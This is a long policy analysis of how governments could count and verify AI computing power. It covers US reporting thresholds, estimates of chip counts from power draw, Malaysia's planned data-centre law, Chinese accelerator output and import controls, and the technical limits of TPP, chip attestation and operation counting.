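| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | about 38,200 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,614 | about 21,700 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

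An operator could also mix these chips and add up their speeds. Three full Ironwood pods, with 27,648 chips in total, would have exceeded the threshold if a fast enough network connected them.

The order did not specify the length of the numbers, which is a weakness. H100s run half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so an operator who chose the 16-bit measure could have had about 101,000 of them before reporting anything. TPP avoids this problem. The networking test was harder to exploit. H100 clusters commonly give each GPU a 400-gigabit-a-second connection, and cutting this to less than 100 would make every exchange of data at least four times slower.

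The remote-access rule also applies to the combined performance of chips, but its limit of 12 million TPP, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits, is about one sixty-seventh of the 2023 threshold. Its purpose is narrower because it restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad, while officials could have used the order to learn about any very large cluster in the United States. The 2023 definition covered only machines in a single data centre, but BIS now counts linked sites together.

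Ansari argues that the order showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from an order that lasted less than 15 months, and he accepts that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a provider wanted to mislead. Neither the United States nor the European Union has an independent technical way to check the computing power that companies report. Electricity use is one possible check, because the site's meter doesn't depend on the operator's records.

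### From megawatts to chips

Large data centres run by the hyperscalers use between 20 and 100 megawatts, according to Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia’s AI data centres go green?*. For a site that draws 50 megawatts, the calculation is:

number of chips = site power × share used for AI ÷ (rated power of a chip × server factor × building factor)

The server factor accounts for the power used by the processors, memory and network cards around each accelerator. A range of 1.5 to 1.8 is a reasonable assumption. The building factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers. It can be as low as 1.1 at the most efficient sites, and 1.5 is a cautious upper figure. Multiplying the two factors gives a site draw of 1.65 to 2.7 watts for every rated watt of its accelerators.

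Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, at 1,000 watts. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The results below assume that every chip runs at its rated power.

| What the 50-megawatt site runs | Number of accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI, on H100s | 26,000–43,000 | 26,000–43,000 |
| Only AI, on B200s | 19,000–30,000 | 46,000–76,000 |
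| Half AI, on H100s | 13,000–22,000 | 13,000–22,000 |
| Half AI, on B200s | 9,000–15,000 | 23,000–38,000 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 |

Even if officials knew that at least half the power went to AI, the highest estimate would be almost six times the lowest. They could narrow the range by finding out which chips the site uses. But accelerators often draw less than their rated power, so a site could hold more of them than officials would calculate from its meter reading.

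A meter also can't distinguish AI from other work. Climate simulations, financial models and studies of how molecules move can keep thousands of processors busy for weeks. Detailed readings from individual servers may help, but Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would mistake other computing for AI training.

Smaller training runs can be hard to detect in a site's total power use. BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the power at a 50-megawatt site. Weather can affect power use much more. Data centres used 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in one week of August 2026, compared with an average of 7% for the year, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Officials attributed the rise to cooling in hot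 weather, though new data centres may have contributed.

Power draw is more useful for testing a specific claim. If an operator says it is running 40,000 H100s at full speed, the site should draw at least 46 megawatts. A reading of five megawatts would show that most of the chips were idle, not yet installed or somewhere else, though an inspector would still have to find out which.

### Malaysia's plan for data centres

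Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Operators would disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where their sites are and who their hyperscale customers are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to monitor data centres throughout their working lives, not only when it approves a project.

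Operators would also pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from holding capacity they won't need for years, but it would also make it expensive to keep up the appearance of a large data centre without running one.

The Digital Ministry expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to the government's approval, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Johari's ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

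Existing law gives Malaysia more control over chips that leave the country than over those that stay. Malaysia has restricted exports of advanced American chips since 2025. But Johari, asked by reporters on 12 November about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, said that if a company bought GPUs for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. Later that month he said agencies were still verifying the facts about the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

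The monthly reports that the United States now requires for shipments to American companies in Malaysia would complement the Malaysian plan.

| | Malaysia's planned disclosure | US monthly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill expected in 2027 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Main subject | The data centre | The delivery |
| Companies | Data-centre operators in Malaysia | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent |
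| Chips | GPUs under US export controls | Advanced chips and servers under US export controls |
| Electricity use | Yes | No |

Morrison Foerster says that the exporter must file the American reports, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as the recipient's duty. Other buyers in Malaysia need a licence, so BIS will have figures for their approved purchases too. If its records showed 10,000 chips going to an operator that declared only 8,000, the two governments would know to ask about the other 2,000. Johari has said that Malaysia would give American officials information about particular sites on request. He has not said whether operators would have to list models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors would visit. Without serial numbers, officials could compare totals but could not check whether the chips declared were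 the same ones that had been exported.

Malaysia's definition of the chips could also leave gaps. Johari said the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, which would exclude Chinese accelerators that aren't subject to them. Read literally, "GPU" would also exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google plans to spend $15 billion on data centres and cloud operations in Malaysia over the next two years, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. If Malaysia wants to know how much AI computing power it hosts, the bill should cover every accelerator above a certain speed, whoever designed it.

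## Chinese accelerators and the controls that Beijing holds

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are outside most of the controls that apply to Nvidia, AMD and Google. A Chinese company designs them, a Chinese foundry makes a growing share of their processors, and Chinese customers run them in data centres that American inspectors can't visit. Washington can still limit production by keeping advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) out of China. But only Beijing can inspect the finished chips or decide who gets them. It also decides how many foreign accelerators Chinese companies may import.

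### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 equals 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share is at most 6% across Epoch AI's ranges.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output for 2025 varied much more. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000, the research firm Bernstein at 700,000 and SemiAnalysis at about 805,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, most of Huawei's output depended on foreign parts, including the processors that TSMC had made for Sophgo.

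Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much smaller. Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's accounts that the company sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, in 2025. Each has about a quarter of an H100's speed, so the year's sales came to fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. To reach it, Cambricon needs wafers from the foundry SMIC, which also makes Huawei's accelerators, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* in Tom's Hardware.

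Alibaba and Baidu design accelerators through their units T-Head and Kunlunxin. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every source of Chinese compute, credits T-Head with 470,000 chips to date and Kunlunxin with 200,000. Most are slow, so together they provide only about as much computing power as 96,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power in the Chinese accelerators ChinaTalk counted.

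The share of Chinese demand that these chips meet depends on whether demand includes rented computing power. TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Soon after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, ChinaTalk counted the existing stock inside China as about 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips, 460,000 of legally imported chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones, which also puts the domestic share at about half. Chinese companies could also use roughly a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, and including those lowers the domestic share to about a third.

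The smuggled and rented totals are rough. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all compute available to China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He relies on Huawei's own data, and he concedes that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even in China.

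### Why China can't make more

SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Large dies are also harder to make on a less mature process. If a process leaves 0.2 random defects per square centimetre, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−0.2 × area in square centimetres), or about 45% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 26% for one of 665. Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For the newer Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. On Epoch AI's figures, the 950 is half as fast as an H100, while the 910C is about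 three quarters as fast.

The 950's TPP, a measure that adjusts for bit length, is 8,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H100. Some comparisons make the 950 look faster. Tom's Hardware places one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. The 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, close to the H100's 1,979 trillion, but its figure is for 4-bit operations and the H100's is for 8-bit operations.

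Memory is a tighter limit than processors. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, when 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. The last column uses Epoch AI's speed for each chip and adds up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

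| Accelerator | Source of its memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

About two fifths of the computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

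The estimate for Chinese HBM is open to doubt. As of November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was reportedly still doing early trial runs of HBM3E, and Huawei doesn't say who makes its HBM. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 14% lower.

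Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack, but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei plans to link 8,192 in its next system. Chips at opposite ends will have to share connections that may become congested, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the system will work.

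### How Beijing decides which chips companies buy

China's government can influence demand as well as supply. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Such a funding condition is easy to enforce because officials already approve the project and its budget, but it doesn't bind a private company that pays for its own data centre.

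For private buyers, Beijing has used security reviews and customs inspections. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Location checks that would make a chip more acceptable to Washington can therefore give Beijing a reason to reject it. Later that year, customs officers began inspecting Nvidia shipments at major ports more strictly, according to the Financial Times.

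Beijing exercises much of this control through private instructions to companies. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Beijing can change such instructions overnight without amending a published rule. Foreign suppliers have trouble planning around them, and outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply them.

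Customs officers can't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and they miss some smuggled ones. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling. It also means Chinese customs recorded many servers that Malaysian customs did not, so Beijing may have had better records of these shipments than Malaysia did.

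### The H200 and two separate permissions

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the following month BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that American customers bought for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips come from Taiwan, testing them meant importing them, and the government charged a 25% tariff, or $6,250 on a chip valued at $25,000. This let Washington collect money from the sales without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

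Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing also had to let the chips in. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases, mainly for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but few deliveries followed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

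James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that larger deliveries began in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would have about two thirds of the computing power of all Huawei's 2026 chips. American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining barrier to moving the chips to the mainland was Beijing's import approval.

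The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were smaller. Either most of the stockpile reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia doesn't count as Chinese, or Nvidia had not yet booked the revenue, or the sources' number is too high.

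On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's reluctance might explain the halt, as might political pressure in Washington. BIS had just issued its remote-access rule, and Nvidia's previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left amid allegations about his relationship with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence.

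The market price suggests that Chinese companies still wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in, they will fill part of the gap left by the H200, though many small chips are a poor substitute for a tightly connected cluster.

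### Minerals as leverage over other countries' chips

Import approvals affect compute inside China, while mineral export licences give Beijing some influence over chip factories elsewhere, because they need materials whose supply China dominates. China has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both, along with antimony, to the United States.

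Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). A separate truce on rare earths, used in powerful magnets, ends on 10 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The short extension lets Beijing reconsider soon after it sees how strictly BIS applies the remote-access rule.

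Washington and Beijing have bargained over minerals and chips together. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, Bloomberg describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. The November rule strained that understanding, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

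Beijing cannot target AI precisely by restricting mineral exports. A gallium exporter knows which company is buying but not which chips the metal will end up in, and a ban would hurt makers of radios and chargers as well as makers of AI chips. The restrictions are useful mainly for bargaining, as in the 2025 deal over chip-design software.

### What Chinese developers run on Chinese chips

Chinese accelerators have made more progress in running models than in training them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, reported that Ascend and Cambricon chips had begun to run strong open models in China, and that developers had started to train some models on domestic hardware.

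*Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has greatly increased the speed at which the Ascend 950DT runs its models but still trains large ones on Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers. This is hard to reconcile with reports that DeepSeek trained its later V4 model on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, unless the Ascends did only part of the work. How the work was divided is not publicly known.

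Huawei has disclosed more about its own models. According to a 2025 paper by its researchers, it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends at roughly 30% of the chips' peak speed. Large training runs on Ascends are therefore possible, at least for Huawei, which has the advantage over outside developers of designing the chips and writing their software.

A model's published files may also hold evidence of which chips it was trained on. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from China. If the method proves reliable, officials could use it without help from the developer or the data centre. But it couldn't show where the chips were, and the developer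 may have rented them abroad.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Defenders of the controls point to how little compute China can make. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, which Epoch AI expects to be around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise the share to 11%. The chips may also perform worse than these figures imply. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The chip's rated speed would suggest about 75%.

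On this view, foreign supply matters a lot. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in opposing it, but he would be unlikely to say this if Ascend chips were an adequate replacement.

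Opponents reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year the United States stopped sales of the H20, and four new buyers joined its top five. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents has grown almost fivefold since 2024. In Epoch AI's model, which uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts, CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Investors seemed to agree with both sides. The day after the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%.

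These figures measure different things. Domestic suppliers can take half of a market that the controls have shrunk, so China's chip industry can grow while the country remains short of compute. Growth rates are more revealing. Huawei's output nearly tripled in 2025, with the help of TSMC's processors and stockpiled memory, but rose by only about two thirds in 2026, well short of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in world sales of computing power. Huawei is therefore expanding quickly but falling behind the world market, which favours the defenders of the controls for now. Their case would weaken if CXMT managed to scale up its HBM production.

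The H200 episode also weakens the argument that selling American chips would keep China dependent on them. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing held most of them at the border. Opponents of the controls can answer that the offer came too late, after the H20 ban had convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. Xu makes a similar point when he says that Huawei's chips are slower than foreign ones but that nobody outside China can cut off the supply. No one can test what Beijing would have done without the 2022 controls, though it was subsidising its chip industry long before them.

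Even a small Chinese share matters for an international standard. In a month, about 65,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. That amount of hardware is about 7% of what Huawei will make in 2026. The keys, firmware and sales records for Huawei's chips are all in China.

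## Technical obstacles to one standard across vendors

A rule that treated chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei alike would need a common unit for adding up their computing power and a common way for each chip to report what it is. If the rule limited training runs as well as hardware, it would also need a way to count the computation each chip performs. Parts of such a standard exist, mostly because cloud customers wanted better security, but they aren't yet compatible.

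### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Export law already has a unit for computing power, total processing performance (TPP), and the remote-access rule sets its limit at 12 million TPP. Exporters have some practice adding up TPP, since the version of the regulations that CustomsMobile showed in August 2026 told licence applicants to sum it for every chip in a shipment. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The same cap would have allowed about 21,400 of Google's Ironwood TPUs.

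A single chip can have several TPPs, because many chips speed up more than proportionally when they work with shorter numbers. The export rules use the highest TPP. They also exclude speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Vendors often advertise speeds that include this gain. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, twice the speed that counts for TPP.

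The table shows how many chips add up to 12 million TPP, rounded to the nearest chip. The speeds of the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta chips come from Tom's Hardware, and the others come from the vendors' specifications.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips, using the 8-bit speed | Chips, using the speed that gives the highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
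| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 997 | 997 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 758 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 596 | 596 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,614 | 325 | 325 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | about 5,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 333 | 222 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 298 | 199 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 6,000 | 250 | 167 |

For the last three chips, the choice of bit length changes the result by a third. AMD's MI355X performs about 10,070 trillion operations a second with 6-bit numbers, twice its 8-bit speed. Because 6-bit numbers are only a quarter shorter than 8-bit ones, the chip's TPP rises by half. A customer who trains a model with 8-bit numbers doesn't benefit from the extra speed, but it still counts toward the chip's TPP. That customer could use 325 Ironwoods without a licence but only 198 MI355Xs, although the AMD chip is only 9% faster at 8 bits.

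The same chip can also have two ratings. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia rates each Blackwell GPU about 10% faster in its GB200 and GB300 systems than on its own. Using the higher rating would reduce the number of B300s in the table from 222 to about 202.

### What the total leaves out

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters again for each new token it writes. Huawei announced two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same TPP but different planned bandwidths, 1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR and 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT. If a model's parameters take up 50 gigabytes, the 950PR could read them 32 times a second and the 950DT 80 times, so the 950DT could answer a single user up to two and a half times as fast. The gap narrows when a chip serves many users at once, because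 it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them.

Nvidia's H20 is a more extreme case. About 5,070 H20s would total 12 million TPP, the same as 758 H100s, but could together read memory about eight times as fast. A cluster of that size would be poor value for training but very useful for running trained models.

The 12 million TPP total also doesn't account for the links between chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained that BIS replaced link speed with performance density in October 2023. Density is a test for individual chips, however, and isn't part of the total. A customer with 325 TPUs in one fast pod therefore has the same aggregate TPP as one with the same number in servers on an ordinary network, though only the first could train a large model efficiently.

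Finally, TPP measures peak speed, which no chip sustains all the time. If TPUs achieve 90% of peak on language models and GPUs 70% to 80%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, then 12 million TPP of TPUs does roughly 13% to 29% more useful work than the same TPP of GPUs. Huawei reached about 30% when training one of its own large models. These percentages depend on the model and software as well as the chip, so a regulator couldn't use a single correction factor for each product.

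Vendors could report memory bandwidth and link speed alongside TPP, since most already publish these figures. Combining all three measures into a single threshold is harder, because training and running models need them in different proportions. TPP is crude, but officials can calculate it from a data sheet and companies can predict the result. That is a good reason to keep it for legal limits, as long as nobody assumes that chips with equal TPP are equally capable.

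### Four specifications for identity and reports

A unit is useful only if officials know which chips are present. They could find out through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware. Industry bodies have standardised several parts of this process.

| Specification | What it defines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | An open-source root of trust that designers can build into their chips | Who issues the chip's certificates, and what the rest of the chip does |
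| SPDM, from the industry body DMTF | Messages that one component of a server uses to ask another for certificates and signed measurements | What most of the measurements mean |
| TDISP, from PCI-SIG | How a protected virtual machine checks a device, locks its settings and exchanges encrypted data with it | Links that don't use PCI Express, the usual connection between a processor and an accelerator |
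| Remote-attestation standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | The roles in an attestation system and a common format for its results | Which facts a report must include, and whom to trust |

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect, in October 2022. That openness would make it easier for rival companies or governments to accept. But the four companies' support doesn't mean that a particular accelerator contains it. Nvidia was already shipping the H100 when Caliptra was announced, so that chip relies on Nvidia's own root of trust. A serious flaw in a shared design could also affect several vendors' chips at once.

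Vendors have gone further with the other three. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs send their signed measurements in SPDM messages. Nvidia added support for TDISP-style protection with Blackwell, and AMD and Intel have built TDISP into recent server processors under their own product names. Nvidia's attestation service returns its results in the IETF's Entity Attestation Token format, which has optional fields for a device's model and location but no standard field for TPP or for the number of operations performed. A group of governments could define such fields fairly easily, but getting every vendor's hardware to fill them in accurately would be difficult.

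Google has published much less about how outsiders can verify a TPU's identity. It may publish more with its confidential TPU, due in 2027, particularly if customers in regulated industries ask to check the chip without relying on Google.

None of these specifications by itself covers a training run on thousands of chips. TDISP protects the connection between a processor and an accelerator, but the chips in a large run exchange most of their data over other links, such as Nvidia's NVLink or Google's own connections between TPUs. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs. They expected Nvidia to add this, and Nvidia has since announced protection for whole racks of its Vera Rubin chips. Amazon was working on its own network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers. Each company is solving the problem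 for its own network, so a verifier would need to understand every solution.

Researchers have also repeatedly published ways to break confidential-computing hardware, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not proof.

### One verifier in a mixed data centre

Suppose an operator in Japan rents 300 H100s, 100 MI355Xs and 64 Ironwood TPUs to a Chinese-owned company. A government verifier wants to confirm the numbers and compare the total with the legal limit.

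The H100s are the easiest to verify. If the verifier receives 300 valid reports signed with 300 different keys, it has good evidence of 300 genuine chips.

The AMD servers' signed reports cover virtual machines but not the MI355X accelerators. If both the processors and the accelerators supported TDISP, the virtual machine could require a certificate from each accelerator before using it and pass the certificates to the verifier. Without them, the verifier can confirm that it has reached genuine AMD servers but must rely on the operator's inventory for the number of accelerators.

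For the TPUs, the verifier may get only a statement from Google that all 64 passed its own checks.

The verifier could now put all three results into the IETF's format, where they would look much the same despite being very different kinds of evidence. A useful standard would have to record in each result whether the underlying statement came from the accelerator, the server or the company.

To work out the total, the verifier looks up the TPP of each model:

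- 300 H100s: 4.75 million
- 100 MI355Xs: 6.04 million
- 64 Ironwoods: 2.36 million

The total is about 13.2 million, so the operator needs a licence. If the verifier had mistakenly used the 8-bit speed of the AMD chips, the total would have been 11.1 million, which is below the limit. The attestations don't prevent this mistake, because they identify a chip but don't include its legal rating. A common standard therefore also needs a maintained list of models and their ratings.

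A more basic problem is that attestation can confirm only the chips that respond to the verifier's request. The operator might have another 200 H100s on a separate network. To detect them, the verifier would have to compare the responses with sales records, electricity use or an inspector's count.

### Counting operations on different chips

Enforcing limits on training requires measuring the computation each run uses, as well as keeping an inventory of chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But two parties can count the operations in the same training run differently, even if both are honest.

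A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two for the model's prediction and four for calculating and applying the correction. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens, would take:

6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A training run counted at 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The simplest version repeats the whole prediction step, which raises the count from six operations to eight per parameter for each training token. The chips then perform 1.12 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, although the finished model is the same.

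Operation counts for the same work can also differ between chips. When a 64-wide block runs on a 128-wide arithmetic unit, for example, half of the unit multiplies padding, so a counter that recorded everything the unit did would show about twice as many operations as one on a chip whose unit fitted the block. Some counters may also record a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while data sheets count it as two. TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, whereas thresholds such as Europe's count each as one operation.

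A rule could define all this precisely, for example by excluding repeated calculations and padding. But a simple meter can't distinguish repeated calculations from new ones, so somebody would have to correct its reading with information about the model. Much of the appeal of an on-chip meter is that a regulator wouldn't need that information. Casper and colleagues, cited by Ansari, propose seven principles for compute accounting and acknowledge that technical ambiguities leave loopholes.

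The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and data sent over its links. Its engineers built them for debugging, and they work well for that. But owners can reach them through the firmware, so the readings are poor evidence against an owner who has a reason to change them. Other vendors have their own counters and tools, which don't necessarily record the same events.

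Ansari compares this approach with two designs that would be harder to cheat. One, proposed by Petrie, scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, 10,000 of these blocks would use at most 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks the 40,000-transistor limit is tight, because protection against physical attacks takes up space too. The other design, FlexHEG's guarantee processor, is easier to protect because it can sit inside one enclosure, but nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

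The guarantee processor is the most promising of the three for a standard across vendors, because companies could in principle put the same part beside any accelerator. It would still have to interpret instructions that differ between a GPU and a TPU. Each company would have to build Petrie's blocks into its own chip, and regulators relying on existing counters would have to work with a separate set of definitions for each vendor. Ansari suggests using existing counters first, for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, and developing guarantee processors for international agreements.

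### Chips already in use

Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Some of those GPUs could therefore still be working in late 2031. Designers can't add a new circuit to them, so a standard that required new hardware wouldn't cover them or any chips sold before that hardware was available.

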